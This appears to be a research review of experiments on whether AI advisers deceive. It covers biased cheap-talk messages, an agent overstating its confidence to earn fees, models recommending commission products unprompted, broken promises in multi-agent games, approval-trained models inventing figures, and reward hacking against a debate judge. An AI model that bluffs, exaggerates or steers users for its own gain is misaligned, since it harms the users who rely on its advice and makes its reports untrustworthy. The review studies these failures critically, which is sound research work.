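Hasani Balyani and colleagues tested eight models in the Crawford–Sobel game, where the adviser sees a number between 0 and 1 (the state) and wants the user's action to exceed it by a set amount (the bias). Four were reasoning models, which work through a problem before they answer: GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Kimi-K3. The others were GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and Llama 3.3 70B. Each prompt gave the state, the bias and the adviser's goal, and asked for one short message. The researchers tested every model on the same 200 states at each of five biases.

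The table shows how much the messages narrowed down the state. A score of 0 means they didn't narrow it down at all, and 1 means they identified exactly which twentieth of the scale it was in. The averages exclude Llama because 16% of its messages broke the required format.

| Bias | Intervals in the most informative equilibrium | Information in that equilibrium | Information from the models |
|---|---|---|---|
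| 0 | the exact state | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 0.01 | 7 | 0.53 | 0.96 |
| 0.04 | 4 | 0.33 | 0.91 |
| 0.08 | 3 | 0.22 | 0.85 |
| 0.12 | 2 | 0.18 | 0.82 |

The models revealed less as the bias grew, as the theory predicts, but at a bias of 0.12 they still revealed about 4.5 times as much as the equilibrium allows. Most of them added the bias to the state and sent the sum. At a bias of 0.01, 99.5% of messages were within 0.002 of that sum. A user could always undo a perfectly consistent shift, so the decline in the last column presumably comes from messages that didn't follow this pattern or reached the top of the scale.

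With a bias of 0.12 and a state of 0.40, the rule produces the message "0.52". What happens next depends on the user.

| User | Action | User's loss | Adviser's loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knows the bias and subtracts it | 0.40 | 0 | 0.0144 |
| Trusts the number | 0.52 | 0.0144 | 0 |
| Hears only "high", as in equilibrium | 0.63 | 0.0529 | 0.0121 |

The trusting user does exactly what the adviser wants, as if he had let the adviser decide. He still does better than the user in equilibrium, because a precise number that is slightly too high helps him more than a vague one.

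The wary user needs to know the model's bias. In the benchmark, the user was a formula fitted to about 160 other messages from the same model at the same bias, each paired with the true state. Few real users have such a record. A user who assumed a bias of 0.12 when it was really 0.01 would end up with an estimate 0.11 too low, much further from the truth than if they had believed the model.

### Is "0.52" an honest answer?

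Whether the message "0.52" is a lie depends partly on what the number means. If it means that the state is 0.52, it is a lie under Sobel's definition, since the state is 0.40. If it means "choose 0.52", it is a self-serving recommendation but not a false statement about the state. The prompts did not specify which meaning applied, and most messages were bare numbers.

By Sobel's test for deception, the message deceives the trusting user but not the user who subtracts the bias. The trusting user is deceived because "0.40" would have led him to the truth. The high scores for information therefore show that the models' messages were easy to decode, but they don't show that the models were honest.

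One of the three prompt wordings described accurate and honest communication as important, and another instructed the model to maximise its own payoff. The wording had a negligible effect. An adviser that prioritised literal accuracy should have dropped the bias under the first wording, but these models generally did not.

A selfish adviser would also add the bias if it expected the user to believe its message. In level-k terms, this is one step beyond telling the truth. Cai and Wang's human advisers varied far more than the models, and some of them usually named the highest number, which hides the state.

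### Telling the models about the equilibrium

The models might have revealed so much because they couldn't work out the vaguer strategy. To check, Hasani Balyani and colleagues told them how many intervals the most informative equilibrium has, then looked for the correct intervals in their messages. Gemini 3.5 Flash stated a correct interval in 84 to 99% of messages, depending on the bias, GPT-5.5 in 65 to 80%, and Claude Sonnet 5 and Kimi-K3 in 20 to 64%. The four models without extended reasoning almost never did.

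A model could produce these intervals from a memorised formula without checking that they suit the game. The researchers therefore ran a control that asked for two intervals too many. At a bias of 0.12, they asked for four, although the first would need a length of −0.47. Despite the instruction, Gemini 3.5 Flash stated an interval from the true equilibrium in 9 to 35% of messages. GPT-5.5 did so in at most 2%, instead sending labels such as "Interval 9" that fitted the false number. Only Gemini's answers suggest that a model compared the number with the game, and even Gemini may have reproduced the standard solution from its training data.

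Advisers usually did worse by following the equilibrium. The hint increased the adviser's loss in 29 of 32 combinations of model and bias. Against a learned formula that undoes the shift, an adviser loses less by revealing everything than by naming only an interval. The experiment therefore can't show whether these models would become vague if doing so reduced their loss.

The first analysis of the hint test was wrong. The program took the first number in each message and converted it to a state on a single scale. This worked for bare numbers, but the program read "Interval 7" as 7 and "between 0.51 and 0.74" as 0.51. At a bias of 0.01, GPT-5.5 had stated a correct interval in 80% of its messages, yet the program estimated that the model used only two intervals and scored its information at 0.17. After the researchers decoded each type of message separately, the estimates rose to six intervals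 and 0.54, close to the equilibrium value of 0.53. They also added a check that searches the text for correct intervals without decoding it. The error did not affect the main result, because nearly all the messages there were plain numbers.

### Why an agent paid for work overstates its confidence

Arghal and colleagues (October 2026) studied an AI agent that tells a user how likely it is to complete a task. The user can do the task himself, which always succeeds, or delegate it, which may fail. A completed task is worth r to him, doing it himself costs effort e, and the agent charges a fee c whether or not it succeeds. If the agent's chance of success is p, delegating is worth rp − c and doing the task himself is worth r − e. He should therefore delegate if

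$$p > 1-\frac{e-c}{r}.$$

In the experiment, success is worth 1 to the user (r), doing the task himself is worth 0.50 (e), and delegating costs 0.10 (c), so he gains from delegating only if the agent's chance of success is above 60%. That chance is 85% on easy tasks and 15% on hard ones, so delegating is worth 0.75 to him if the task is easy and 0.05 if it is hard. The agent earns its fee either way and can report only "85%" or "15%".

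Suppose that half the tasks are easy, half the agents are honest, and the other half always claim an 85% chance of success. Two thirds of the "85%" reports then come from easy tasks, and agents who report 85% succeed 62% of the time. The user should still delegate. If only 40% of agents were honest, the success rate would fall to 59%, and the user should do every task himself.

Complete honesty cannot be an equilibrium in this game. If the user believed every report, he would blame bad luck for any failure after a report of "85%", because honest agents also fail 15% of the time on easy tasks. An agent with a hard task could then claim 85%, collect the fee and keep its reputation for honesty.

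Once the user expects some bluffing, an agent that fails can lose future work. In the example with half the agents honest, if an agent claims an 85% chance of success and then fails, the chance that it is honest drops from 50% to 13%, and the user stops delegating to it. Bluffing on a hard task earns one fee now but has an 85% chance of losing the next one. If the two rounds matter equally, the agent still gains by bluffing on every hard task. If the current round carries less than about 46% of the weight, the agent bluffs on only some of them. An agent whose reputation would survive a failure always bluffs.

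The user sees how well the agent performs only if he delegates, which gives the agent a reason to get itself rejected. Even an easy task carries a 15% risk of failure. If future fees matter much more than the current one, the agent may prefer to report a 15% chance of success on an easy task, giving up the fee to avoid a failure the user would see. In equilibrium, this can happen only if the user thinks that fewer than half of agents are honest. He has to treat a low report as at least as good a sign about the agent as a high one, and honest agents make this harder to sustain because they report 85% on every easy task.

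### How often a model bluffed

Arghal and colleagues then put OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b in the agent's place. They told it the true chance of success for each task, so it did not have to estimate its own ability. When its chance was 15%, it claimed 85% on 56% of the tasks. It very rarely hid an easy task, reporting 85% on 98% of them.

The prompt described the model as a "strategic" agent whose payoff came from fees and whose reports did not have to match the truth. The 56% measures how often the model bluffs in a role that permits bluffing, and is weak evidence of how often it would bluff in ordinary use. Five versions of the prompt produced rates from 56% to 86%, and the lowest came from the version that required the model to first write down its expected payoff from each report.

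The model bluffed less than it should have in theory. In cases where an agent should always bluff, it did so 72% of the time. This may be because it underestimated how likely the user was to delegate. In cases where the user was certain to delegate after a high report, the model's written estimates put the chance at 68% on average. A model that understood this user better would probably have bluffed more.

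These bluffs can eliminate the value of delegation. If half the tasks are easy, an honest agent gains the user about 0.125 per task. If every agent instead behaved like gpt-oss-120b, a trusting user would gain about 0.123 per task from the easy ones and lose 0.126 on the bluffs, leaving him slightly worse off than with no agent. Arghal and colleagues estimate that users lose an average of 68% of the gains from delegation. Their estimate is lower partly because they assume that half the agents, on average, are honest. They also assume that strategic agents always claim 85% in the second round, which the experiment did not test.

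A user who knew how the agent behaves would recover only 29% of that loss. The rest is unrecoverable because the agent now gives the same report for easy and hard tasks, so even a suspicious user can't tell them apart. More capable agents reduce the loss but don't eliminate it. If every agent were strategic and faced mostly easy tasks, a trusting user would still lose 36% of the possible gains.

The researchers also gave the same model real multiple-choice mathematics questions, once on their own and once as part of the game, and let it report any confidence from 0 to 1.

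| | Asked plainly | Asked in the game |
|---|---|---|
| Average confidence | 82% | 86% |
| Correct answers | 73% | 67% |
| Correct when confidence was at least 90% | 87% | 74% |
| Gap in confidence between right and wrong answers | 29 points | 14 points |

The model's overconfidence rose from about 10 points to 19, but more than half of the increase came from a drop in accuracy that the researchers could not explain. The last row is a clearer sign of distortion, because it shows that right answers became harder for a user to tell from wrong ones. More than half of the reports in the game were exactly 100%.

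### Recommendations on commission

Everyday advisers usually recommend something rather than report a number. In *Scheming Ability in LLM-to-LLM Strategic Interactions*, Pham (2025) had one model play a restaurant consultant and another play a tourist who wanted authentic Hawaiian food. The consultant knew that one restaurant suited the tourist and the other was overpriced but paid a 20% commission. The models were GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Llama 3.3 70B.

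One prompt told the consultant to lie if necessary to earn the commission, and most models then succeeded nearly every time. The other prompt only asked it to balance business needs against its reputation, but three of the four models still recommended the commission restaurant in most trials when the tourist fully trusted the consultant and both could see past consultations. Claude 3.7 Sonnet recommended it 85% of the time. When the tourist had doubts, GPT-4o, Gemini and Llama recommended it in at most half of trials.

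When a model chose to mislead the tourist without being instructed to, it succeeded at least 95% of the time in most cases. However, the tourist was easy to mislead, because its prompt described it as having little time to look for alternatives and expecting to book whatever the consultant suggested. The consultant's prompt also described a blogger with a history of promoting her sponsors, which may have encouraged the model to stay in character.

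In *The Point of No Return*, Merrill and Srivastava (2026) did not instruct the models to deceive. In one of their five settings, an investment adviser earns its highest commission on a product with the lowest expected return and the highest risk. In another, a used-car seller answers a buyer's questions about a car whose defects only the seller knows. They ran three small models distilled from DeepSeek's R1 (two based on Qwen and one on Llama) and GPT-OSS-20B many times from the same starting point, and kept one honest and one deceptive answer from each set of runs. The same model could therefore answer honestly or deceptively in the same situation. Because they kept equal numbers of honest and deceptive answers, the sample doesn't show how often each occurs.

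To find where in its reasoning a model becomes likely to deceive, the researchers cut the reasoning off after a given sentence, had the model finish the text 50 times, and measured the share of deceptive endings. In 16 to 58% of the deceptive cases, depending on the model, a single sentence raised that share by more than 30 percentage points. On average, this sentence came a little past the middle of the reasoning. In the other cases, the share rose more gradually or was already high from the start.

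A model can also adopt the conflict of interest of the person it reports to. *Loyalty Capture* (2026) tested models that advised an executive whose bonus depended on a profit target. In one trial, projected income was $30,000 below the target of $9.8 million. The model mentioned the bonus in its reasoning, added that its assessment must be objective, and then recommended ending a research project, citing the lead chemist's departure and better short-term returns from other products. A single trial can't show that the bonus caused this advice. In other trials, models openly gave the bonus as a business reason for their recommendation, and disclosing a conflict of interest doesn't help if the adviser treats it as a reason to follow the advice.

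An adviser can also steer a user by choosing which questions to ask. *Selective Elicitation as a Commercial Influence Channel* (2026) simulates a shopping assistant that asks about the feature on which a sponsored product does best. For example, it might ask a laptop shopper how much battery life he needs but never ask about weight, which he cares about more. He answers truthfully and the recommendation fits his answer, but he can still end up with the wrong laptop, even though the assistant has told him nothing false.

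### Promises between models

Other experiments test whether models do what they say they will do. In these, a model announces its next action rather than a fact that only it knows, so they test promises more than advice. The announcements are still cheap talk, because the model faces no penalty for acting differently.

In *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) assigned each of nine models a promise and then let it choose an action in private. The models were Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5, GPT-5-mini, GPT-5-nano, Gemini 3 Flash, DeepSeek-V3.2, Llama 3.3 70B and two versions of Qwen3. On average they broke the promise in 56.6% of scenarios, and most models' written reasoning showed little sign that they noticed. But because the experimenters chose the promises, the models may not have treated them as their own.

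In a second study, *When Agents Lie* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), the models wrote their own announcements. Groups of five played six games for ten rounds each. Every round, each model made a private plan, announced an action, saw the others' announcements and then chose what to do. The table shows how often models acted against their announcements in groups where all five members were the same model.

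| Model | Lowest rate | Highest rate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 15% (Weakest Link) | 97% (Diner's Dilemma) |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0% (Weakest Link) | 62% (Volunteer's Dilemma) |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 10% (Tragedy of the Commons) | 99% (El Farol Bar) |

In the Diner's Dilemma, five diners split the bill equally, so each gains by promising to order a cheap meal and then ordering an expensive one. In Weakest Link, everyone's reward depends on the lowest effort in the group, so a false promise of effort can hurt the model that makes it. No model was consistently honest or dishonest across games.

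Broken announcements did not always harm the other players. Llama broke 98% of its announcements in the Diner's Dilemma, but mostly by announcing the expensive meal and ordering the cheap one. Its groups averaged 2.99 points per player. GPT-5.2 groups broke their announcements almost as often but got 2 points per player because everyone ordered the expensive meal.

In the games with the most broken announcements, more than 90% of the breaks matched the model's private plan. This looks like premeditation, but the prompt had separate items for the planned action and the planned announcement, which may have suggested to the model that they could differ.

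Experience sometimes made models more truthful. In the Diner's Dilemma, Claude broke all of its announcements in the first round but only 6% in the second. In a game about contributing to a shared pool, GPT-5.2 went from breaking nearly 100% of its announcements to breaking 1% by the ninth round. But GPT-5.2 never improved in the Diner's Dilemma, and it became less truthful over time in the Volunteer's Dilemma, where someone has to bear a cost for the group.

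Models could also be truthful without cooperating. When Shi and colleagues mixed Claude and GPT-5.2, both at first promised to order cheap meals and then ordered expensive ones. By the fourth round, they still ordered expensive meals but truthfully announced them beforehand. A lone Llama model among four Claude models earned 0.02 points a round, compared with their 2.62, because it tended to believe their promises and order the cheap meal.

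Messages can help models even when nothing guarantees that they are true. In *Cheap Talk Stabilizes Strategic Interaction in LLM Agents*, Lorè, Zhu and Heydari (2026) had pairs of small models play four repeated games with and without a one-sentence message before each round. The models were versions of Gemma 2, Granite 3.3, Falcon 3 and Qwen 2.5 with 7 to 9 billion parameters. With messages, the models switched actions between rounds 19% of the time instead of 64%, and earned between 0.4 and 1.0 more points per round on a scale from 0 to 5. Most of the change came from Qwen and Granite, which had been alternating between the two actions almost mechanically. The messages made play steadier, which could happen whether or not they were accurate.

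### Disclosure in one game, bluffing in the next

| Experiment | What the model could send | What it gained from | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hasani Balyani and colleagues | Any short message, usually a number | An action slightly above the state | Near-full disclosure, shifted by the bias |
| Arghal and colleagues | "85%" or "15%" | Any delegation | "85%" on 56% of hard tasks |
| Pham | One of two restaurants | Only the worse restaurant | Up to 85% recommended it unprompted |
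| Shi and colleagues, single round | Nothing, since the promise was assigned | Depends on the game | 57% of promises broken |
| Shi and colleagues, ten rounds | An announcement of its own action | Depends on the game | 0 to 99% of announcements broken |

These experiments differ in many ways, so comparing them can only suggest what makes a model deceive. The type of message probably explains much of the gap between the first two rows. A model that reports a number on a scale can exaggerate and still send a different number for each state, so the user could correct for the exaggeration. If the model has only two possible reports, exaggerating means giving a hard task the same report as an easy one, and the user can't tell them apart. A wider scale doesn't guarantee disclosure, though. On the mathematics questions, gpt-oss-120b could report any confidence but still sent 100% more than half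 the time.

In the current round, that model stood to lose nothing if the user became too confident. Its only reason to hold back was the risk of losing the next fee after a failure. In the Crawford–Sobel game, an adviser loses immediately if the user goes further than the adviser wants, so a small, regular exaggeration is enough. The adviser in that game also loses less by being honest. With a bias of 0.12, it gives up only 0.0144 by getting the user to act on the true state, whereas an agent with a hard task, or a consultant whose commission comes from the worse restaurant, gives up the whole fee or commission for that round.

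Some prompts affect advisers more than others. Asking for honesty barely changed the messages in the Crawford–Sobel game, but the rate of bluffing in the Confidence Game varied by 30 points depending on the prompt's wording, with the same payoffs. The user's wording can matter too. *Just Ask for a Table* (2026) found that a request of a sentence or two (about thirty tokens) stopped twelve models from favouring sponsored products, except when the sponsored product was harmful.

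Memory has no consistent effect either. Seeing the results of earlier rounds led Claude and GPT-5.2 to announce their actions more truthfully in some games, where false announcements no longer fooled anyone. But in Pham's experiment, models with access to past consultations still misled a tourist who trusted them completely. A record of past interactions seems to make these models more truthful only when the other side uses it.

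## Does competition for users make AI advisers more honest?

Competition can make AI advisers more honest if users choose between them by the results of their advice, but it can reward fabrication if users choose by how the advice reads. Collina and colleagues extended the theory of competition in persuasion to AI providers. They assume that users judge by results, and prove that such users can get honest advice even if they can't trust any single adviser. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained language models to win over simulated audiences who saw only their messages, and the models became less honest in most tests.

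### Two advisers with drugs to sell

One example in Collina and colleagues' paper is a doctor who consults AI advisers sponsored by drug companies. Each adviser's objective favours both better treatments and its sponsor's drug. Suppose there are two drugs, A and B, and each patient needs one of them. Prescribing the right drug earns the doctor 10 points, and prescribing the wrong one earns him nothing. Each adviser gets the same points as the doctor, plus 15 if he prescribes its sponsor's drug. Each adviser therefore gets the most points if he prescribes its sponsor's drug to everyone, including patients who need the other one.

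| Patient needs | Doctor prescribes | Doctor's points | A's adviser | B's adviser | Advisers' average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | A | 10 | 25 | 10 | 17.5 |
| A | B | 0 | 0 | 15 | 7.5 |
| B | A | 0 | 15 | 0 | 7.5 |
| B | B | 10 | 10 | 25 | 17.5 |

Every prescription earns exactly one adviser the bonus, so the advisers' average is always the doctor's payoff plus 7.5. Their biases cancel out. Collina and colleagues' condition is a general version of this. If u is the user's payoff and $U_i$ is adviser i's, there must be a constant c and weights $w_i$, none of them negative and adding up to 1, such that

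$$\left|\sum_i w_i U_i(a,\theta) + c - u(a,\theta)\right| \le \varepsilon$$

for every action a and state θ. In the example, each weight is one half and the error, ε, is zero. The biases don't have to be equally strong. If B's adviser had a bonus of only 5, weights of one quarter for A's adviser and three quarters for B's would still cancel them out.

Suppose 60% of patients need drug A. Without advice, the doctor prescribes A to everyone and averages 6 points. If A's adviser were his only source, it would give him no information, because he already prescribes its drug to everyone. If B's adviser were his only source, its best rule would be to recommend B for every patient who needs it and for two thirds of those who need A. As in the urn game, its recommendation would be just credible enough for him to follow, and he would still average 6 points.

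A lone adviser with a strong bias often leaves the user little better off. Yachbes and Tardos (2026), in *Quantifying Theoretical AI Alignment Guarantees*, studied an adviser that wants the user to answer "yes" to as many questions as possible, while the user wants to answer correctly. They proved that when the adviser uses its best strategy, the user gets at most 1.5 times what he would get without advice. If the answers are independent, he gains nothing from the advice.

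With both advisers, the doctor learns which drug every patient needs. If either adviser reveals everything, the doctor averages 10 points, A's adviser averages 19 and B's averages 16, so the two advisers together average 35. Any outcome that is worse for the doctor gives the advisers less than 35 in total, so at least one of them would do better by revealing everything. That means no such outcome can be an equilibrium.

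A bias that both advisers share doesn't cancel out. If company A sponsored both, neither would say anything useful, and the doctor would be back to 6 points.

The advisers also have to take each other into account. Collina and colleagues show this with a judge who hears a prosecutor and a defence attorney. She gets 2 points for a correct verdict and 1 for a wrong one, and two thirds of defendants are guilty. If each lawyer decides what to disclose as if the other didn't exist, the judge averages 5/3 points, although full information would give her 2. She could get the same 5/3 by convicting everyone without hearing from either lawyer.

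### What the theorems assume

Collina and colleagues prove three versions of their result. In all of them, each company commits in advance to a rule for how its model will respond in any conversation, much as it would by training a model and releasing it with fixed weights. The user knows these rules, perhaps from experience with the models.

In the simplest version, the user talks to every adviser, works out correctly what their answers imply and takes the best action. This guarantees him a payoff within 2ε of what he would get with a perfectly aligned adviser. The proof requires that such an adviser could always lead him to the best action, so it doesn't matter which adviser reveals the truth.

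Another version allows for a less calculating user, who honestly reports in every round of conversation how good he thinks each action is and usually picks a good action, though not always the best one. An aligned adviser only has to be able to teach him roughly what each action is worth. The proof also assumes that his information and the advisers' overlap, so that having one makes the other less useful. But this guarantee has little bearing on conversations of realistic length. With two actions and payoffs between 0 and 1, the formulas require more than 100 trillion rounds to ensure, with 95% probability, that his estimates are within 0.1 of the truth. His estimates might become that accurate far sooner in a real conversation, but the theorem doesn't guarantee it.

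In the remaining version, which is closest to competition for users, the user tests all the advisers and then relies only on the one whose advice gives him the best results on average. The proof needs no further assumptions about how much an aligned adviser could teach him. In the drug example, suppose A's adviser would wrongly recommend A to 10% of patients and is otherwise honest. B's adviser can get the doctor to choose it instead by wrongly recommending B to only 9%. A's adviser can then win him back by going down to 8%, and so on until neither makes any false recommendations. Each adviser wants to be chosen only because otherwise its rival decides which patients get the wrong drug.

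This depends heavily on each company committing to its AI model. If a company could change its model after the doctor had signed up, it could attract him with honest advice and then return to promoting its own drug. Collina and colleagues acknowledge that cheap-talk models, in which advisers cannot commit to a strategy, may become more relevant as AI agents change over time. They also note that equilibria in games like these are hard to compute, so real companies may not reach one.

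### Simulated markets

Collina and colleagues simulated the version in which the user picks a single adviser. The advisers were tables of payoffs rather than language models. Two of the three sets of payoffs were invented, and the third came from film ratings, with the fans of six genres as advisers to an average viewer. In groups of up to six advisers, the user always got at least the guaranteed minimum and usually more. In most cases, adding a second adviser improved the user's result significantly. But the simulated user always knew which adviser would serve him best, so the simulations don't test whether real users would choose well.

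The researchers also tested whether a weighted combination of models can match a user's preferences when no single model does. They had GPT-4.1 mini judge 1,000 moral scenarios using one prompt to represent the user and 100 rewordings of it to represent the advisers. The best weighted combination had about half the squared error of the best single rewording. When they used average human film ratings as the user's preferences, combining models reduced the error by more than 70%.

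These results are encouraging, but the theorems assume the combination is close for every action and state, and a low average error can hide a large error in a few cases. Rewording a prompt produces fairly haphazard differences, but companies with similar business models might all be biased in the same direction.

The guarantee described so far covers only one user, or many users who want the same thing. *Personalization Aids Pluralistic Alignment Under Competition* (Collina, Goel and colleagues, 2026) extends it to users with different preferences. If companies can tailor their models to each user, competition still serves everyone under a similar condition. If each company has to offer everyone the same model, it can happen in equilibrium that no user learns anything useful. A company may withhold information from everybody because that information would lead some users to do things the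 company dislikes. A company without rivals could use personalisation to exploit each user separately, so the benefit of personalisation depends on competition.

### Models trained on approval

El and Zou had two small open models, Qwen3-8B and Llama 3.1 8B, write sales pitches for electronics, campaign statements for congressional candidates and social media posts about news stories. They told the models to be persuasive but stay faithful to the product description, biography or article.

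For each item, the model wrote two versions. GPT-4o mini then played 20 people with different biographies, who read both versions, commented on them and chose one. El and Zou trained the model to produce the version most of them chose, along with the reasoning behind it. In a variant, they also trained the model to predict the comments.

The table shows how often each trained model beat its untrained version, where 50% would be a tie. It also shows the share of messages that GPT-4o flagged for misrepresentation in the sales task and for invented figures in the other two tasks.

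| Task and model | Wins, trained on choices | Wins, trained on choices and comments | Flagged before training | Flagged, trained on choices | Flagged, trained on choices and comments |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales, Qwen | 50.1% | 50.5% | 0.9% | 1.4% | 1.3% |
| Sales, Llama | 56.3% | 55.9% | 2.3% | 2.4% | 2.6% |
| Elections, Qwen | 52.4% | 53.0% | 5.7% | 7.0% | 7.2% |
| Elections, Llama | 54.2% | 54.9% | 5.1% | 6.4% | 6.4% |
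| Social media, Qwen | 55.4% | 57.5% | 1.7% | 4.0% | 4.8% |
| Social media, Llama | 52.8% | 52.4% | 7.8% | 6.6% | 5.5% |

Most of the increases in flagged messages are small in absolute terms. The clear exception is Qwen on social media, where the share of posts with invented figures almost tripled. Llama's posts, by contrast, won more often and contained fewer invented figures. Populist language in campaign statements also rose, from 27% to 30% for Qwen and from 23% to as much as 25% for Llama.

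The paper's abstract makes the pattern look stronger and neater than this. It pairs a 6.3% increase in sales with a 14% rise in deceptive marketing, but the two figures come from different training methods. When Llama gained 6.3 points in sales, its misrepresentation rate rose by only 5.7%. The 14% rise is from 2.28% to 2.60% of pitches, or about three more in every thousand. GPT-4o checked the pitches three times, and in two of the checks the rate was the same before and after training.

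The election figures combine results from two models. Llama's vote share rose 4.9%, but the 22% rise in disinformation and the 12.5% rise in populism came from Qwen, which gained only 2.4 points with that method. The social media figures belong together, but they leave out Llama's decline.

"Disinformation" also has a narrow meaning here, covering only figures in a message that were not in the source. The check would catch a post saying that a bombing killed 80 people when the article said at least 78, but it would miss a false claim without numbers.

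El and Zou repeated the experiment with simulated people described only by age, sex, education level, income and place of residence. Populism and misrepresentation rose again, but invented figures in campaign statements did not increase on average. Qwen's sales results especially weaken the case that success requires dishonesty. Training on choices and comments barely improved its win rate with the original audience, yet misrepresentation rose by 40%. With the new audience, the same method raised its win rate by almost 8 points and misrepresentation by only 6%.

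Real people also favored the trained Llama's pitches, with 38 participants preferring them in 56% of 925 comparisons. They only said which description would make them more likely to buy, so they never found out whether it was accurate.

The rival in training was another draft by the same model, so a company without competitors could train a model the same way. Much of the harm may therefore come from rewarding approval rather than from competition itself. *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization* (2026) cites other studies in which training on feedback made models manipulative or dishonest, and attempts to prevent this by adding rewards designed specifically to discourage deception.

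More deception doesn't always win more users. The bidders in *Evolving Deception* deceived more when they had explicit permission to, but they didn't win more often. In longer negotiations, some of the strongest models won 66% of the time with permission and 80% without it.

### Judging by results or by impressions

The two studies reach different conclusions mainly because their users know different things. El and Zou's simulated customers saw the pitches but not the product descriptions. One trained model said that a watch case was made of silicone, which the description didn't mention, and the customers couldn't check this. The doctor in the drug example knows how well each adviser's patients do on average, so a false claim can't make an adviser more attractive to him.

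The advisers' incentives also differ. El and Zou rewarded their models for being chosen, like pundits, whereas Collina and colleagues' advisers have a stake in what the user does, like sellers. This difference probably matters less, because if the doctor chose by average results, an adviser rewarded only for being chosen would also do best by giving the most useful advice. The doctor would need results from many patients, though, because a client who switches after one bad outcome can reward an adviser for contradicting its rival.

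Many real users fall between these extremes. A programmer can run a model's code and soon see whether it works. Someone who asks which candidate would manage the economy better may never find out whether the answer was right, and has to judge it largely by how it reads.

### Where AI debate fits

Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed AI debate in 2018. Two models argue for opposing answers, and a judge picks the winner. The judge decides based on what he reads, as in El and Zou's experiment, but in debate each model can also attack the other's claims. The hope is that honesty will be the best strategy because, in a line quoted by Collina and colleagues, "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie."

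*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 68 people who held either mainstream or sceptical views about COVID-19. Participants judged whether factual claims were true, before and after hearing from GPT-4o. In debates, one copy of the model argued that the claim was true and another that it was false, and accuracy rose from 63% to 70%. With a single adviser, which argued for the wrong answer about half the time, accuracy fell from 61% to 60%. When the single adviser argued for the wrong answer to people who had started out right, about half of them changed their minds.

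Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, found a similar pattern with unfamiliar science and technology topics, using Claude Opus 4.5 as the adviser. People's accuracy rose from 41% to 58% after a debate and fell from 51% to 49% after they heard a single adviser. The debate group started well below 50%, so part of its gain may be a return towards chance. With about 90 people in one group and 80 in the other, the gap in final accuracy could also be due to luck. Rahman and colleagues' larger set of 896 sessions is stronger evidence that debate beats a single adviser.

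Neither experiment suggests that refuting a lie is easy. After a debate between two copies of the same model, 30% of judgments in one study and 42% in the other were still wrong. The arguments in Carro and colleagues' debates were no more than 100 words per turn, which may have made it harder to expose a false claim.

Carro and colleagues also found mixed results when weaker AI models acted as judges. Debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 85% to 90% but lowered that of Gemma 3 4B, a small open model, from 72% to 48%. When three copies of Claude Sonnet 4 discussed a debate afterwards, a lone judge with the right answer gave it up 26% of the time, while a lone judge with the wrong answer corrected it only 18% of the time. This pattern reversed in panels of different models. Carro and colleagues suggest the result from the Claude panels may challenge the idea that lying is harder than refuting.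 However, they had instructed some judges to hold false beliefs, and those judges may have held on to them more firmly.

The debaters in the experiments above had not been trained to win. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a model from Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash class on mathematics problems, with a weaker model as the judge. When they rewarded the model only for persuading the judge that its solutions were right, the judge's approval kept rising while the share of correct answers eventually fell. They then added a critic, another copy of the model, which earned more when the judge rejected the solution. Accuracy peaked at 74.7% with the critic, compared with 72.6% without it, and stayed near its peak for much longer. Training on the correct answers raised accuracy to 77.3%.

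The critic could mislead the judge too. In early runs, it wrote longer and longer critiques and won on almost every problem, because the judge favoured length. Kenton and colleagues fixed this by limiting critiques to 150 words, but they note that the limit can also stop a critic from explaining a real mistake clearly.

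## Can people recognise misleading AI advice, and what protects them?

People who can judge an AI adviser only by its arguments are poor at recognising when it is misleading them. They do better if they promptly learn whether each piece of advice was right. Disclosing the adviser's financial interest has made little difference in experiments with chatbots, and it left clients worse off in an experiment with human advisers.

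### Learning from an adviser's record

*Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments on how people respond to an adviser's past mistakes. Participants answered 30 two-option questions about science, logic and probability. They then discussed five of the questions with an adviser, for up to five minutes each, and could change their answers. The researchers told the adviser which answer to defend. In the first four conversations, it always, half the time or never defended the right answer, depending on the participant's group. In the fifth, it always disagreed with the participant. The AI adviser was GPT-4.5 in the first three experiments and GPT-5 in the last.

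The table shows how often the adviser persuaded people in the fifth conversation. In the first two experiments, that conversation was about the question they had felt least sure of, and in the others it was about one they had answered confidently.

| Experiment | People advised | Feedback after each answer | Adviser always right before | Right half the time | Always wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
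| 1 | 123 | Yes | 95% | 80% | 61% |
| 2 | 128 | No | 90% | 88% | 89% |
| 3 | 106 | Yes | 67% | not tested | 21% |
| 3 | 97 | No | 38% | not tested | 48% |
| 4, AI adviser | 140 | Yes | 90% | 55% | not tested |
| 4, human adviser | 123 | Yes | 51% | 45% | not tested |

Without feedback, the adviser's record made no detectable difference. Even the gap between 48% and 38% in the third experiment could easily be due to chance. When people received feedback, they became much more wary of an adviser that kept being wrong.

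In the third experiment, the fifth conversation was always about a question the participant had answered correctly, with an average confidence of 95%, and the adviser defended a wrong answer. When participants had received feedback, an adviser that had told the truth in the first four conversations talked 67% of them out of the right answer, compared with 21% for one that had lied throughout. The 67% is therefore not a measure of how often people followed good advice. Without feedback, the previously truthful adviser persuaded only 38%. So feedback protected people from a persistent liar, but it seems to have made them more vulnerable to an adviser that told the truth four times and then lied, like the enemy in Sobel's model of credibility. The first two experiments show much less of this effect (95% against 90%), perhaps because almost everyone gave in anyway.

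Feedback also didn't make people wary enough. In the first experiment, an adviser that had been wrong all four times still persuaded 61% of people, compared with the roughly 40% who would have switched by chance given their own uncertainty.

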